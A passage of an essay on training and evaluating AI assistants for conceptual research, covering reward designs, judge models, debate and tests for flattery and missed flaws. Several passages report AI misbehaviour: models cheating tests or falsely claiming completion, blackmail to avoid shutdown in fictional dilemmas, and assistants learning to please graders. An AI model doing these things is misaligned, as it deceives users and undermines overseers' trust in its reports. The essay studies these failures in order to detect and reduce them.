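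Automating checkable research has gone well since he wrote this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built AI researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them look for training methods to fix ten known faults in small language models, including sycophancy. Five AI researchers worked on each fault for up to two days, and their methods were scored on public benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on benchmarks the AI researchers had never seen.

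On all seven faults that human researchers also worked on, the best AI method beat the best human idea. The humans were experienced, but they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues chose this kind of problem partly because they could use a benchmark to test whether a fix works, instead of relying on fallible human judgment. Their success therefore supports the first part of Carlsmith's plan but doesn't show that the rest will work.

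A reader of Carlsmith's essay raises an objection that applies to any conceptual assistant. A researcher can usually check the assistant's claim when it names an idea that a paper is missing, but has nothing to check when it says that nothing is missing.

The same reader gives an example from neuroscience. Some sources say that nerve cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals in about 1 millisecond, and others say about 10. The reader thinks the shorter figure comes from measuring how fast the chemical leaves the gap between two cells and assuming reabsorption removes it, when it mostly drifts away. Repeating both measurements would produce the same two numbers. Carlsmith answers that an experiment could probably test this explanation once somebody suggests it. That is true, but it doesn't help a researcher whose assistant never suggests the explanation.

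Another commenter offers two more modest goals. The assistant should bring up any relevant consideration it knows well, and it shouldn't be much worse at this than human researchers. Developers could test the first goal by asking a model in one conversation how the chemical leaves the gap, showing it the faulty paper in another, and seeing whether it makes the connection.

Developers could also estimate how many flaws reviewers have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a theory, another finds 15, and 10 of the flaws are on both lists. If the reviewers worked independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the theory has about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 flaws. The reviewers have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. But the estimate is too low when reviewers share blind spots. If the reviewers were two copies of the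 same model, 14 flaws might be on both lists. The estimate would then be about 21, which is how many they found, and the theory would seem to have no flaws left to find.

### Expert ratings as a reward

A more direct approach is to have experts rate arguments against a rubric, train a judge on the ratings, and use the judge to score an assistant. The LMCA dataset could supply the ratings. The assistant would write an objection to a position, the judge would estimate how strong and central the objection is, and reinforcement learning would make high-scoring objections more likely. The experiment with Qwen suggests that a few hundred ratings are enough to improve a judge considerably, but it didn't use the judge to train an assistant.

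Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, train assistants on rubric scores. Two language models rate each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. Because an assistant can learn to exploit its judges' biases, Suh and colleagues use three other models to judge the trained assistants on a benchmark. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't protect against biases that both groups of judges share.

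Raters' taste is also a problem in conceptual work. More than half of the LMCA arguments have only one rater, so an assistant trained on them might learn what one careful philosopher finds central and pass that view on to everyone who uses it. Developers could recruit raters from rival schools and keep their scores separate. An objection that both schools rate highly is probably good, and one they disagree on may be worth showing to the researcher with a note about which school would reject it.

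A rubric can also cover the conversation, for example by giving points if the assistant asks for a case before it offers a definition. This is easy to check, but the assistant can earn the points by asking Altair for a case he has already given. A better item would give points if his answer changed what the assistant did next.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

A good question often looks worse than a bad draft if the judge sees only one reply. CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues developed, therefore scores a reply by what happens afterwards. A second language model plays a user who has a goal in mind, and the two models continue the conversation for a few turns. The method then gives the conversation a score of roughly

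S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S measures how close the final work is to a reference answer, such as a published article or the correct solution to a maths problem. The middle term is a penalty for length, which can't exceed 1, and λ sets how severe it is. J is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was. The reward for the reply is the average score over several simulated continuations.

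For example, if an immediate draft leads to conversations with an average S of 0.3, a length penalty of 0.6 and a J of 0.4, its reward is 0.1. If a question leads to an S of 0.5, a penalty of 0.4 and a J of 0.8, its reward is 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One model immediately writes code that also deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks which tool the user prefers. The code scores higher when helpfulness is judged from the first reply alone, but the question scores higher once the simulation includes the next two or three turns.

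Wu and colleagues used this method to train Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, on three kinds of task. The last column shows the version that kept learning from new simulated conversations during training:

| | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained with CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the finished article to the target (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
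| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity while writing articles (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity, as measured by an AI judge, improved the most, and it was also part of the reward. In a separate study, 201 people wrote a document with one of the three versions. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. One user praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", which is close to what a conceptual researcher wants.

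The trained model also asked too many questions. On a test with ambiguous and unambiguous questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. But it failed to answer directly in 28% of the unambiguous cases, up from 10%.

For conceptual work, S is the main difficulty, because nobody has a reference definition of optimization to compare Altair's with. If developers delete S, the reward measures only whether a response is engaging and brief, and an assistant could score well with short praise for the user. Developers could instead use old research problems, with the concept the field eventually adopted as the reference. An assistant helping an eighteenth-century electricity researcher would then be rewarded for steering him toward the modern theory of charge. That might teach the assistant to recognize good concepts, or to steer everyone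 toward concepts it already knows.

The simulated user is the other weak point. In CollabLLM, a model plays the user from a description. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with this kind of simulator and another with a simulator fitted to real people's messages to chatbots. When 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the one trained with the role-playing simulator to an untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fitted simulator to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time.

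Role-playing models are too cooperative. They state what they want clearly and answer questions in an orderly way, while real people withhold information, change direction and get annoyed. The first assistant had learned to work with its simulated partner. It outscored the untrained assistant on the rubric by 20 points out of 100 with that partner, but by only 12 with the more realistic simulator. Using a larger model for the fitted simulator helped, but using a more capable model for the role-play didn't.

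This seems to conflict with the gains that Wu and colleagues found among real users after training with role-played ones. But the studies differ in several ways. CollabLLM's reward includes a reference answer, which may have kept the model from learning only to please the role-played user, and the two teams started from different models and asked people different questions. Fitting the simulator to real people is probably worth the effort either way. The gains on Suh's benchmark were largest for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, with no clear gain in maths or coding.

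Even a realistic user simulator may be wrong for training an assistant to help with unformed ideas. Suh and colleagues tell each simulated user what the real user wanted, based on a summary of the whole conversation. If they did this with the researcher who talked about "sticky" goals, the simulated researcher would know from her first message that she meant the special hold of the first goal. The real researcher worked that out by answering questions. An assistant trained with the simulated one would learn to extract an idea the user already has, which is a different skill from helping someone form one.

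### Debate and decomposition

Some researchers would rather improve the judge than the reward formula, an approach called scalable oversight. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and the winner gets the reward. Researchers hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one, so that the judge has to check only the step the debaters disagree on. In decomposition, people or models split a question into smaller ones that are easier to judge, then combine the answers.

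Suppose one debater says that the definition with B and T captures optimization, and the other objects that it would count a bottle cap. The judge's task is easier because she no longer has to evaluate a whole theory, but she still has to decide whether a bottle cap optimizes, which is what Altair was unsure about in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that existing methods assume one person can answer each small question correctly, while in fuzzy research some of these questions are matters of judgement on which experts disagree. They think decomposition is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true. The criticism carries some weight because Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with colleagues in 2018, co-wrote the paper.

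Debate also does little to supply ideas that both debaters lack. If both are copies of a model that never comes up with the bottle cap, the judge won't hear about it. Rewarding debaters for winning might make them search harder, but they still won't find ideas the model can't produce.

Putting the answers back together is another problem. When the parts are steps in a proof, the whole is correct if every step is. But the answers to parts of a conceptual question are often probabilities, and these can depend on one another in ways that are hard to see. For example, three statements could be made about a toss of two fair coins: the first coin is heads, the second coin is heads, and the coins match. Knowing whether one statement is true doesn't help you predict either of the others, but if you know whether two are true, you can work out the third. So a judge who compared research findings two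 at a time could wrongly conclude that they were independent.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest one way to reduce the evidence that people have to combine. An AI agent reads a large body of research and writes a few new papers that capture what it found. A second agent sees only the new papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the first agent's reward. A computer can score this, and people would have much less to read. But the method rewards the first agent for preserving the original conclusions whether or not they are right. For example, papers summarizing nineteenth-century physics would have scored well for accurately conveying its mistaken belief in the aether.

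### Correcting passages and rewarding variety

Demski's idea of highlighting a faulty passage and writing a correction would give a model more precise feedback than a thumbs-down. If a reply has ten sentences and one of them replaces "fool" with "perturb", a thumbs-down counts against all ten. A correction identifies the faulty sentence and supplies a replacement. Developers could train the model to prefer the corrected sentence to the original in the same context. The preview Demski wants would then show the researcher what else had changed, such as whether the model had learned to keep people's odd words or never to use a synonym.

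This was a suggestion, so there are no results to report. It would probably work best for faults that a researcher notices immediately, such as a changed word or an invented reference. It can't correct a mistake that the researcher doesn't see, and a researcher who is fond of a bad idea may "correct" the assistant's best objection. Developers would therefore need to treat corrections of style and substance differently. They could let users decide how an assistant talks to them but have someone else check any correction that removes a criticism.

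None of these rewards encourages an assistant to suggest different framings to different people. To encourage that, developers could have the model answer the same question many times and reward answers that are both good and unlike the rest. Multiplying the scores for quality and distinctiveness works better than adding them, which can reward nonsense. Suppose a sensible answer scores 0.7 for quality and 0.2 for distinctiveness, while a strange, useless one scores 0.1 and 0.9. Adding puts the useless answer ahead, 1.0 to 0.9, whereas multiplying puts the sensible one ahead, 0.14 to 0.09.

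Chen and colleagues tried a simpler approach with their AI researchers, rejecting any proposal that an AI judge considered too familiar. With this filter, the best method against sycophancy scored 64 for novelty instead of 39, and the best one against power-seeking scored 66 instead of 42. The human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. Sometimes the results improved too. This shows that a model can produce less familiar ideas when its familiar ones are rejected, though the filter didn't train the model to offer them unprompted.

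They also found that AI researchers that explored a wider range of methods did no better than those that explored a narrower range, and that giving five of them different human ideas to start from didn't help. But each team was trying to raise known scores. In a preparadigmatic field, people also need variety because they may be pursuing the wrong goal, and a benchmark score doesn't measure that benefit.

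Chen and colleagues measured variety by sorting proposals into families and calculating the entropy, which is higher when proposals are spread more evenly. Ten ideas split equally among five families have an entropy of 2.3 bits, while seven in one family and one in each of three others have about 1.4. The families came from a review of existing research. That is reasonable for training methods, but it would be a bad basis for rewarding new concepts, because a truly new one might end up in the nearest old family, which would build conceptual rounding into the reward.

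### Training on something else and hoping it carries over

Developers can check answers in mathematics and code, so they could train a model mainly on those and hope that it also becomes better at conceptual work. The results on LMCA give some reason to doubt this. Developers probably train models to use extra thinking time mostly on such checkable tasks, and that extra time barely helped the models of 2025 on LMCA. People sometimes point out that models write well even though writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers could train models on it directly.

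A substitute task closer to the target skill might work better. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will become good at predicting the wrong thing. Developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over without a way to judge the new tests.

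For a conceptual assistant, the equivalent might be to predict which objections to an old theory later turned out to matter. Those predictions can be checked, though only for theories that people have finished arguing about. Using many theories from many fields would be important, because when Chen and colleagues had their AI researchers optimize for one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

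The best evidence that training can carry over comes from a different problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

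They then tried examples in which the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could get what they wanted by breaking a rule and asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens of these examples (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

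Another result from Kutasov and colleagues is especially relevant to training on approval. They tried choosing examples by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, and this worked even less well than just keeping the examples where the AI behaved properly. They think the preference model's scores were a poor guide to how to behave in these situations.

The same method could be used for conceptual help, but teaching reasons seems more likely to change what a model is inclined to do than to give it an ability it lacks. Claude presumably already knew that blackmail is wrong and had to learn to act on it. For conceptual help, a supervisor in the training conversations might ask how to respond to a student who has a vague idea about agents, and the assistant would explain why it is too early for a definition and what to ask first. This could well teach a model to wait before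 proposing axioms. But even if a model knows that it should ask for cases, it may not be able to tell which case would expose the weakness in a new idea.

Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less optimistic. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the best of the many datasets they tried, while Lindsey describes how such training usually goes. Kutasov and colleagues also saw poor generalization when they trained on dilemmas resembling the test, which improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who trains an assistant on conversations about agents should expect it to behave differently when the topic is temperature.

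Later training might also undo the gains. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains survived reinforcement learning, but Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether the fixes from Chen's AI researchers would last through extensive training on other tasks.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained on any of these rewards can instead learn to work out what the grader will score highly and produce that. Models have already done a crude version of this in coding. On impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples, according to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite.

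A conceptual assistant could similarly ask for cases, keep a researcher's odd words and finish with a bet just because graders like these habits. Nobody would notice as long as the graders and the researcher want the same thing. The difference would show in situations the rubric doesn't cover, such as when a researcher needs the assistant to stop asking questions and admit that the whole approach is hopeless.

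Developers could test whether the assistant is trying to please its graders or help researchers. They would teach a copy of it that its graders like named frameworks and that researchers dislike them, then give it the sentence about sticky goals. If the copy responds with "Goal Inertia," that suggests it is writing for the graders. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so reading the assistant's written reasoning may not be enough. His team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity instead.

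### A possible recipe

Nobody has tested the following proposal as a whole. It combines the parts that have worked elsewhere and replaces the reference answer with something a conceptual researcher could supply.

Developers would begin by training on conversations in which an assistant responds to unformed ideas and explains its reasons. Experts from rival schools would write or correct these conversations. If this takes as much text as Kutasov's advice data, developers would need 1,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens each. At an hour of expert time per conversation and $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the conversations would cost $150,000, which is very little for an AI company. Finding the experts would be harder. If the 35 or so people expected at the agent foundations conference did all the work, each would spend almost 30 hours on it. The examples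 should therefore come from several fields, which is a good idea anyway if the effects of training tend to stay narrow.

Next, the assistant would practise on simulated researchers fitted to real conversations, with the participants' permission. Each simulator would have access only to what the real researcher had said up to that point, not to the paper she eventually wrote.

The reward would have three parts. Before a real conversation starts, the researcher privately lists cases and marks which ones her concept should include. Afterward, a judge applies the resulting definition to the hidden list, and the first part of the reward is the share of cases on which the judge agrees with her. Simulated conversations that branch off from the real one can use the same list. The second part comes from separate exercises in which the assistant reads old theories and must find flaws that experts already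 know about. The third is a rubric score from judges trained on the ratings of several schools.

It would be best to combine the three parts using their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. An assistant then can't make up for failing one part by doing very well on another, which is also why Chen and colleagues score their methods this way. An assistant that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 gets about 0.70. A flattering assistant that scores 0.9 on the cases and 0.95 with the judges but only 0.05 on finding flaws gets 0.35, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.63. Early in a conversation, when the assistant is suggesting framings, developers could also multiply the reward by how much its suggestions differ from one attempt to the next.

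Finally, developers would keep some experts and some fields out of the training. If the assistant's reward keeps rising while these experts see no improvement, the assistant is probably learning to please its graders, and the developers should stop training.

The weakest step is the hidden list. It rewards a definition for matching what the researcher thought at the start, which meets Carnap's criterion of similarity but ignores his criterion of fruitfulness. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they changed their answer on a case people had been sure about, and this reward would have penalized an assistant for suggesting the change. The researcher could revise her list after the conversation, but then the assistant could earn a reward by talking her into revising it. Developers could ask outside experts whether the revision was an improvement, but that would again train the assistant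 on approval.

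## How could one tell whether an assistant helped?

Experts whom developers keep out of the training can warn of a problem only if they can tell a helpful assistant from a merely pleasant one. The easy measures are whether researchers liked the assistant, how well their drafts read, how many ideas they had and how experts rate those ideas. Any of these measures can go up while the research gets worse.

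### Satisfaction, fluency and counting

Satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the assistant helped in the debugging experiment, where students rated the chatbot that ruined their results about as helpful as the one that improved them. One chatbot in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people rate flattering AI in everyday tasks, had instructions to avoid saying "I don't know" if that might make the user less confident. When Altair asks whether a bottle cap optimizes, "I don't know" may be the best answer anyone has, but few people would rate it highly.

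Fluent writing is weak evidence that an idea is good, now that a model can make any draft read well. Counting the ideas an assistant suggests is also a poor measure of its help, because it leaves out the time people spend discarding them. Suppose an assistant suggests 30 definitions, and a researcher spends 20 minutes testing each one against her cases. She spends ten hours and keeps one. An assistant that suggested three definitions, including the good one, would have taken an hour of her time, but it would score a tenth as high on a count of ideas.

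### Ratings before and after anyone tries the idea

Expert ratings sound safer, but they depend heavily on when the experts give them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers in natural language processing each turn a randomly assigned idea into a project. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers didn't know which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from either, wrote 181 reviews. Experts had already scored the same ideas before anyone tried them:

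| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas went from leading to trailing on every scale. With only 43 projects, their final deficit could be due to chance, but their scores fell more than those of the human ideas, and that difference is statistically significant. On the overall score, the difference was about 1.35 points, the sum of the AI ideas' initial lead (0.79) and final deficit (0.56). This is partly why it was easier to detect than the deficit alone.

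The early ratings were also of little use for picking individual ideas. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few ideas, chance alone could plausibly produce a correlation of up to about 0.4, so the study may have missed a moderate link.

The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Early reviewers often assumed that the method would work, which later reviewers could check. One AI idea excited reviewers because native speakers would judge a model's answers in different languages. Whoever carried out the project used a language model instead, and a reviewer counted this as a weakness. Six AI ideas lost their human evaluations in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

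All the ideas were about prompting techniques. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also more than two years old, so today's models may well propose better ideas. The warning about early ratings depends less on the model, because the ratings of human ideas were hardly more predictive than those of AI ideas.

In conceptual work, testing an idea means letting someone else use it. Experts could rate a definition of optimization on the day Altair writes it, and again after a colleague has spent a week applying it to new cases and trying to prove something with it. Perturbation Memory Theory, the invented theory of agents, might get a good first rating, but by the end of the week the colleague would probably have found the uncle and his card trick.

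### Models as judges

Developers could save a lot of time if a model could judge ideas before people tried them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to a large machine learning conference, with the results removed. The models had to decide whether each proposal's planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis. Reviewers of the full papers had found 458 of the proposals unsound.

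On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones, so their approval is only slightly more informative than that of the invented assistant that approved nearly every hunch. If 5% of a researcher's proposals are sound, approval from such a model raises the chance that a given proposal is sound to about 6%. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal under the stricter one.

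The reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so nobody knows how closely a second person would have matched the first. The newest models in the test were from early 2026, and their successors may be better judges.

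In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Fable 5, on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, even after they had discussed their differences and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. One reader of *TASTE* objected that people seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model had done little thinking, so neither had given a considered opinion. That objection seems fair, especially for proposals that might take months to carry out.

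Another way to tell is to compare what models propose with what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI and computing up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which a language model compared with papers that people published in 2026. It compared the problem, motivation, approach and other parts separately, and rarer matches counted for more. By this measure, the 2026 papers covered only about 11 to 14% of one another's ideas, and the agents reached 18% of that level on average. The agents matched the problems in human papers more often than the approaches, but even on problems they fell well short of the human level.

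Matching human ideas is a doubtful measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout, an old model from Meta, matched more human ideas than any other model tested, yet human reviewers rated its proposals lowest. Matching could be even more misleading in a young field. An assistant that perfectly predicted the physics papers of the 1890s would have proposed a lot of work on the aether, which physicists later abandoned.

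Zhong and colleagues tested whether unmatched AI proposals, those with no human counterpart, were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told the sources. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, they gave the papers 71, the AI proposals 50, and the unmatched proposals among them 47. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weak. However, people who publish a paper usually know whether their approach worked, while the agents had not tried theirs, and none of the six models was among the strongest available.

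Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have a model choose experiments for a fixed research problem, while a separate coding agent runs them. They compare how much computation the model's choices and an expert's choices need to reach the same result. By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. *rTaste* (2026) also cites studies in which models predicted which of two published ideas would score higher on a benchmark. A developer can therefore have more confidence in a model's choice between experiments than in its choice between definitions.

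### The same idea, yours and a stranger's

None of these benchmarks measures how an assistant works with a person. To test for flattery, a researcher can paste the same half-formed idea into two new chats. In one she says the idea is hers, and in the other she says she found it in a stranger's notes and has no opinion about it. The assistant rates the idea from 0 to 10 each time. Its flattery score is the average difference between the two ratings over perhaps 40 ideas.

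Half of the ideas should be ones that people have already tried and found to be bad, because an assistant that gives every idea an 8 is useless but gets a perfect flattery score of 0. Suppose an assistant gives a stranger's good ideas a 7 and bad ideas a 4, but gives the researcher's good ideas an 8 and bad ideas a 7. Its flattery score is 2, the average of the 1-point and 3-point increases. More importantly, the gap between good and bad ideas shrinks from three points to one when the ideas are the researcher's.

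An assistant could pass the test by recognizing it, or by keeping its ratings equal while praising her idea much more warmly in the text. Scoring the tone as well can penalize good manners. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers had people's replies rewritten to show that the writer had listened to the other side. An automatic measure of social sycophancy then flagged almost every reply as validating or more positive. A better check would be to remove the pleasantries and see whether the same objections remain.

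Researchers have run similar tests. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares 21 ways of presenting an opinion, including as the user's own and as someone else's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes an experiment that puts a user's belief in the third person to see whether the model defers to it less. According to *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), Shaikh and colleagues found that sycophancy was greater when users made statements than when they asked questions, and that first-person wording increased it. The version with half-formed research ideas is still a proposal, but it would take only an afternoon once somebody had collected the ideas.

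### A flaw planted early

A good assistant should remember an awkward detail when it starts to matter. Suppose the researcher with "sticky" goals mentions in her second message that the coins in the new maze were twice as big as the keys. Twelve messages later, she concludes that the first goal an agent learns has a special influence on it. The assistant should point out that the agent may just have seen the larger coins first.

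Each flawed test conversation needs a twin in which the coins and keys are the same size. The score is how often the assistant raises the problem in the flawed conversations, minus how often it raises it in the twins. An assistant that raises it in 80% of the flawed conversations and 70% of the twins scores 10 points, while one with rates of 60% and 5% scores 55. Testers could also record how many messages the assistant took to raise the problem, because an objection is less useful after the researcher has written her introduction.

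An assistant could pass a test for spotting planted flaws by ending every reply with a dozen doubts. To prevent this, testers could count only the objection that the assistant calls most serious. They should also plant some of the flaws in the assistant's own earlier messages, since models may be slower to question what they appear to have said themselves.

Ho and colleagues ran a simpler version with the flaw in a single document. When they altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model was much less sensitive to subtler flaws, so a test with only blatant ones would make an assistant look far more vigilant than it is. The long-conversation version is still only a proposal. Even a good version would measure only whether assistants find the kinds of flaw that testers know how to plant, so it would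 leave out those that the whole field overlooks.

### What the formal version lost

To test for premature formalization, a researcher privately writes down ten cases and marks which ones belong to her concept. The assistant then helps her write a definition and lists what the definition leaves out. She makes her own list of losses before reading the assistant's. If she names five losses, and the assistant lists three of them plus three others that she thinks don't matter, then the assistant found 60% of the losses she named and half of its warnings were useful.

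A colleague then classifies the ten cases using only the definition. If the colleague's answers match the researcher's on only six, the definition has lost part of what she meant, whatever she or the assistant believes. A colleague is useful here because the researcher, after an afternoon spent on the definition, may read her original meaning back into it.

An assistant could score well on its list by warning about everything, or by steering the researcher toward cases that fit. The private marks prevent some of this steering. But the researcher may have changed her mind for a good reason, so she should explain each change to someone who hasn't seen the conversation.

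This test is also a proposal. The closest test researchers have run is Mohammad and Sheikh's check on formal translations, which starts with sentences that are already precise.

### Many researchers, one vague problem

Testing for homogenization requires a group, so sixty researchers could each receive the same vague paragraph, such as a description of the agent that went back to collecting coins. Half would work with the assistant and half without, and each would write one page stating what the problem is, which concepts it needs and what would show the framing to be wrong. People who don't know who had the assistant would then sort the pages by framing. This sorting needs human judgment because the usual measures of distance between texts can confuse framing with wording.

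One simple score is the effective number of framings, which is 1 divided by the chance that two randomly chosen people share a framing. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose four different framings, that chance is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number is about 3.3. If 70% choose one framing and 10% choose each of the other three, it is about 1.9.

Each group of thirty people still produces only one such number. To check whether the difference between the groups is more than luck, researchers can shuffle the 60 pages into two random groups of 30, recalculate the difference, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. They should also use several problems, since the assistant might repeatedly suggest the same framing for one of them.

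An assistant could score well by handing out framings at random, including silly ones. Experts should therefore count only framings that someone could reasonably pursue, and each researcher should have to defend their framing a week later without the assistant.

People have run experiments like this on slogans and essays, but not on researchers' framings of an open problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the distribution of models' ideas with the distribution in published papers. That is a good way to find a general skew in what models suggest, but it doesn't show how the suggestions affect researchers, who may ignore them.

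### Replaying history

Historical episodes are attractive as tests because we already know which concepts proved fruitful. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed what he calls the Einstein test. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, describes it as a way to recognize human-level AI. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test is still a proposal, but researchers have built parts of it.

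Asking a modern model to pretend that the year is 1911 isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge related to the question only through cause and effect. The survey lists several models trained from scratch on old text. One of the largest is Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Willison, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). That cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, since the training text could include many years of writing about relativity. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a smaller model trained only on text from before 1900, with extra training on physics.

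Later knowledge can leak into these models even through transcription. Talkie's developers used older software to convert scanned pages into text because modern AI transcription tools can insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for leaks that uses questions about 2,344 dated events. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, it was probably trained on later text. But the test's designers chose the events with the help of a modern model, so the check may miss leaks of obscure material, such as a half-forgotten physics paper that could reveal the answer.

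Another approach is to disguise the episode. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's terminology and asks models to solve them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such a disguise matters. It gave a fairly small OpenAI model pairs of explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. One pair contrasted Dan Shechtman's quasicrystals, which have an orderly pattern that never repeats, with Linus Pauling's view that they were ordinary crystals grown together. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names and in 48% when the names were replaced, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

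Memory probably explains some of that drop, but it can't explain all of it. Two of the five episodes were invented, so the model had no history to remember, yet its accuracy on those fell from 83% to 25%. Replacing the names may also have removed meaning that someone reasoning without relying on memory would need. In the relativity episode, replacing the names hid too little. The model still got it right every time because the formula is recognizable whatever the symbols are called.

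A failure in Hassabis's test would be hard to interpret, because a model trained only on old text has far less to learn from than a modern one and may just be too weak. Success would be impressive if nobody had hinted at the answer, but developers who already know it can give hints without meaning to, by choosing which anomalies to mention or by rewarding the model for steps in the right direction.

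The test would also measure whether a model can make a discovery, rather than whether it can help someone else make one. Testing an assistant requires someone to play the confused physicist of 1911, and living physicists can't because they already know relativity. Another period model could play the part, starting from a real letter or notebook. The assistant would get points for raising considerations that later mattered and for keeping the physicist from abandoning a promising idea. The test should include as many failed ideas from the period as successful ones. Otherwise, an assistant could score well by encouraging everyone.

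### A trial with real researchers

An assistant could pass all these tests and still make no difference to research. To find out whether it makes a difference, developers could compare the ordinary model with a "patient" version that asks for cases and keeps the researcher's words. Everything else should stay the same. In the writing study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, for example, every version of the chatbot received the same task instructions, and only its persona varied.

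Each researcher would spend four hours developing an unformed idea, then describe the resulting concept in two pages without any AI. Over the following week, a colleague would try the concept on new cases. Experts would then read the two pages, review the colleague's results, and rate the concept from 1 to 10.

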